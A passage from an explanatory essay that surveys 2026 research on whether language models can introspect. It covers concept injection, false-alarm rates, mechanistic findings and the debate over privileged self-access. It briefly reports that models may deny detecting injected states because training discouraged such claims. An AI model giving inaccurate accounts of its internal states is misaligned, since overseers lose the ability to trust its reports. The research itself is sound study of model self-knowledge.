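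Their checks also make some of the detections less convincing. Injections at certain layers made Qwen report an injected thought in another model about as often as in itself. Even at a layer where this happened less, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials at one injection strength. Lindsey had found no such tendency, but he used unrelated questions, and the false answers appear mainly when the question resembles the original one. At the better layers, the models still reported injected thoughts more often than they gave any of these false answers.

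Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for what produces the detections in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model. By default, some components late in the network push the model to answer "No". When a concept is injected, earlier components suppress these late ones. Different concepts activate different early components, but these act on a common set of later ones, which would explain how a model can detect an injection without identifying it. Naming the concept depends on largely separate parts of the network.

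They also found that training a model to refuse certain requests hides some of its ability to detect injections. When they removed the internal pattern that drives refusals, Gemma detected far more of them.

| Model | Study | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | about 20%, naming it correctly | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
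| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with refusals removed | Macar and colleagues | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| The same, before training as an assistant | Macar and colleagues | about 40% | 42.3% |

The last row shows why researchers have to count false alarms. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, its answer was yes about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was an injection, so the answer gave no evidence of one. Another model could distinguish the two cases only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

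A model's denials need the same caution. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that signs of an injection appear in a model's middle layers and fade sharply in the last few. One suggested explanation is that training has discouraged models from claiming unusual abilities. If so, a model may say "I don't detect anything" partly because it has learned to.

### Whether noticing a change is introspection

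Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that results like these do not yet establish introspection. Their first requirement is that the model could not have produced its report from the input alone. Some earlier studies fail this test. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well or better, so the task required no privileged access.

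Concept injection passes this test, because the text stays the same. But Singh and colleagues also require that the model represent its own state *as* its own state. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeds a threshold could detect many injections without representing the altered state as its own.

The researchers added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the text that it was obsessed with some concept and injected nothing into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classed these trials as injected thoughts. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, both models failed to distinguish manipulated text from injected thoughts. Their reports seem to depend on whether something is unusual, not on whether anyone has tampered with their activations.

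This is a serious objection to saying that the models detect *injections*, but it counts less clearly against introspection. The strange instruction also changes the model's internal state, and someone can be right that she feels odd without knowing whether bad news or a drug caused it. Singh and colleagues allow that a genuine monitor might not identify where a state came from, but they argue that the original experiment cannot distinguish such a monitor from the smoke alarm.

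Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a harder task. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model where it was. They scored only the first word of the answer, so the model could not use earlier words in its answer as a clue. Three models found the right place in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing among the ten places. One small group of components affected whether the model reported a change, and another helped select the place. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal activity, the model tended to report no change, even if the second group carried the location.

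The models were worse at recognising when there had been no injection. With the digits 0 to 9 as labels in shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of such trials. The researchers also kept only the concepts that each model located best, so the averages are probably higher than they would be for concepts in general.

Zou and colleagues reply to Singh's team that noticing an internal change *is* a form of introspective access, provided the report meets Lindsey's conditions. The dispute is partly about how much "introspection" should require and partly about whether anything in the model represents the model's own state. Accuracy scores alone cannot settle the second question.

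In November 2026, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues tested how hard it is to locate an injection, a change made to a model's activations, in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the model's later activations. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. The classifier also did better than chance on networks with random weights. An injection therefore leaves a trace that is easy to read, and a model that can locate one may have little access to the rest of its processing.

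OLMo's success before any training as an assistant may be compatible with Macar's finding that such models cannot tell whether an injection has occurred, because OLMo only had to say where a change was. A model with a strong tendency to say yes when asked whether there was a change can still pick the right sentence. Zou's models also failed to locate random patterns, which were used in half of OLMo's trials. Rubin and colleagues altered the activations for every word of a sentence at the first layer, by four times their typical size, so their changes were probably much easier to find. When the changes were made at a slightly later layer, OLMo was right only 37.7 per cent of the time.

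A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. This is a fair summary, but most of the favourable results concern something researchers had put into the model, so they provide less evidence about its reports on ordinary decisions.

### Where a true report can come from

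If the model that answered "stay" also says, correctly, that it did so because of the exam, its explanation could have arisen in three ways.

If a language model answers "stay" and says it did so "because of the exam", that explanation could have come from its training. Many stories and conversations contain people who stay in to study, so the explanation is likely to follow "stay". The model might give it even if the exam had made no difference to its answer.

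The model could also have inferred the explanation from its own output. If it wrote a paragraph about the unread chapters before answering, it could have read that paragraph and cited it. Anyone else who read the paragraph could give the same explanation.

Alternatively, whatever internal process made the exam affect the model's answer could also have caused the report. If so, the explanation should change when researchers weaken the exam's influence without changing the text. Only a report caused in this way resembles an observation, and the resemblance may be slight. In the prefill experiment, an internal state influenced the report, but the report was still false.

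A model's statement "I could have said 'go'" can arise in the same three ways. It could easily come from training, since models have read many people saying that they could have chosen differently. The model could infer it from a written answer that wavered between the two options. Or the statement could draw on the probability of 0.3 that the model gave to "go" before the draw, which was something inside the model that corresponded to the other answer. Researchers could test this by keeping the text the same, reducing that probability to 0.001, and seeing whether the model became less likely to say that it could have said "go". None of these experiments did that, although Llama's predictions of its own second letters suggest that such information can reach a report.

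Even if a model could report perfectly that it gave "go" a probability of 0.3, the report would not show that it could have said "go". If the temperature was 0, the program would have picked "stay" every time. The network does not receive the temperature setting, so the researcher would still have to rerun the choice to find out whether "go" was possible.
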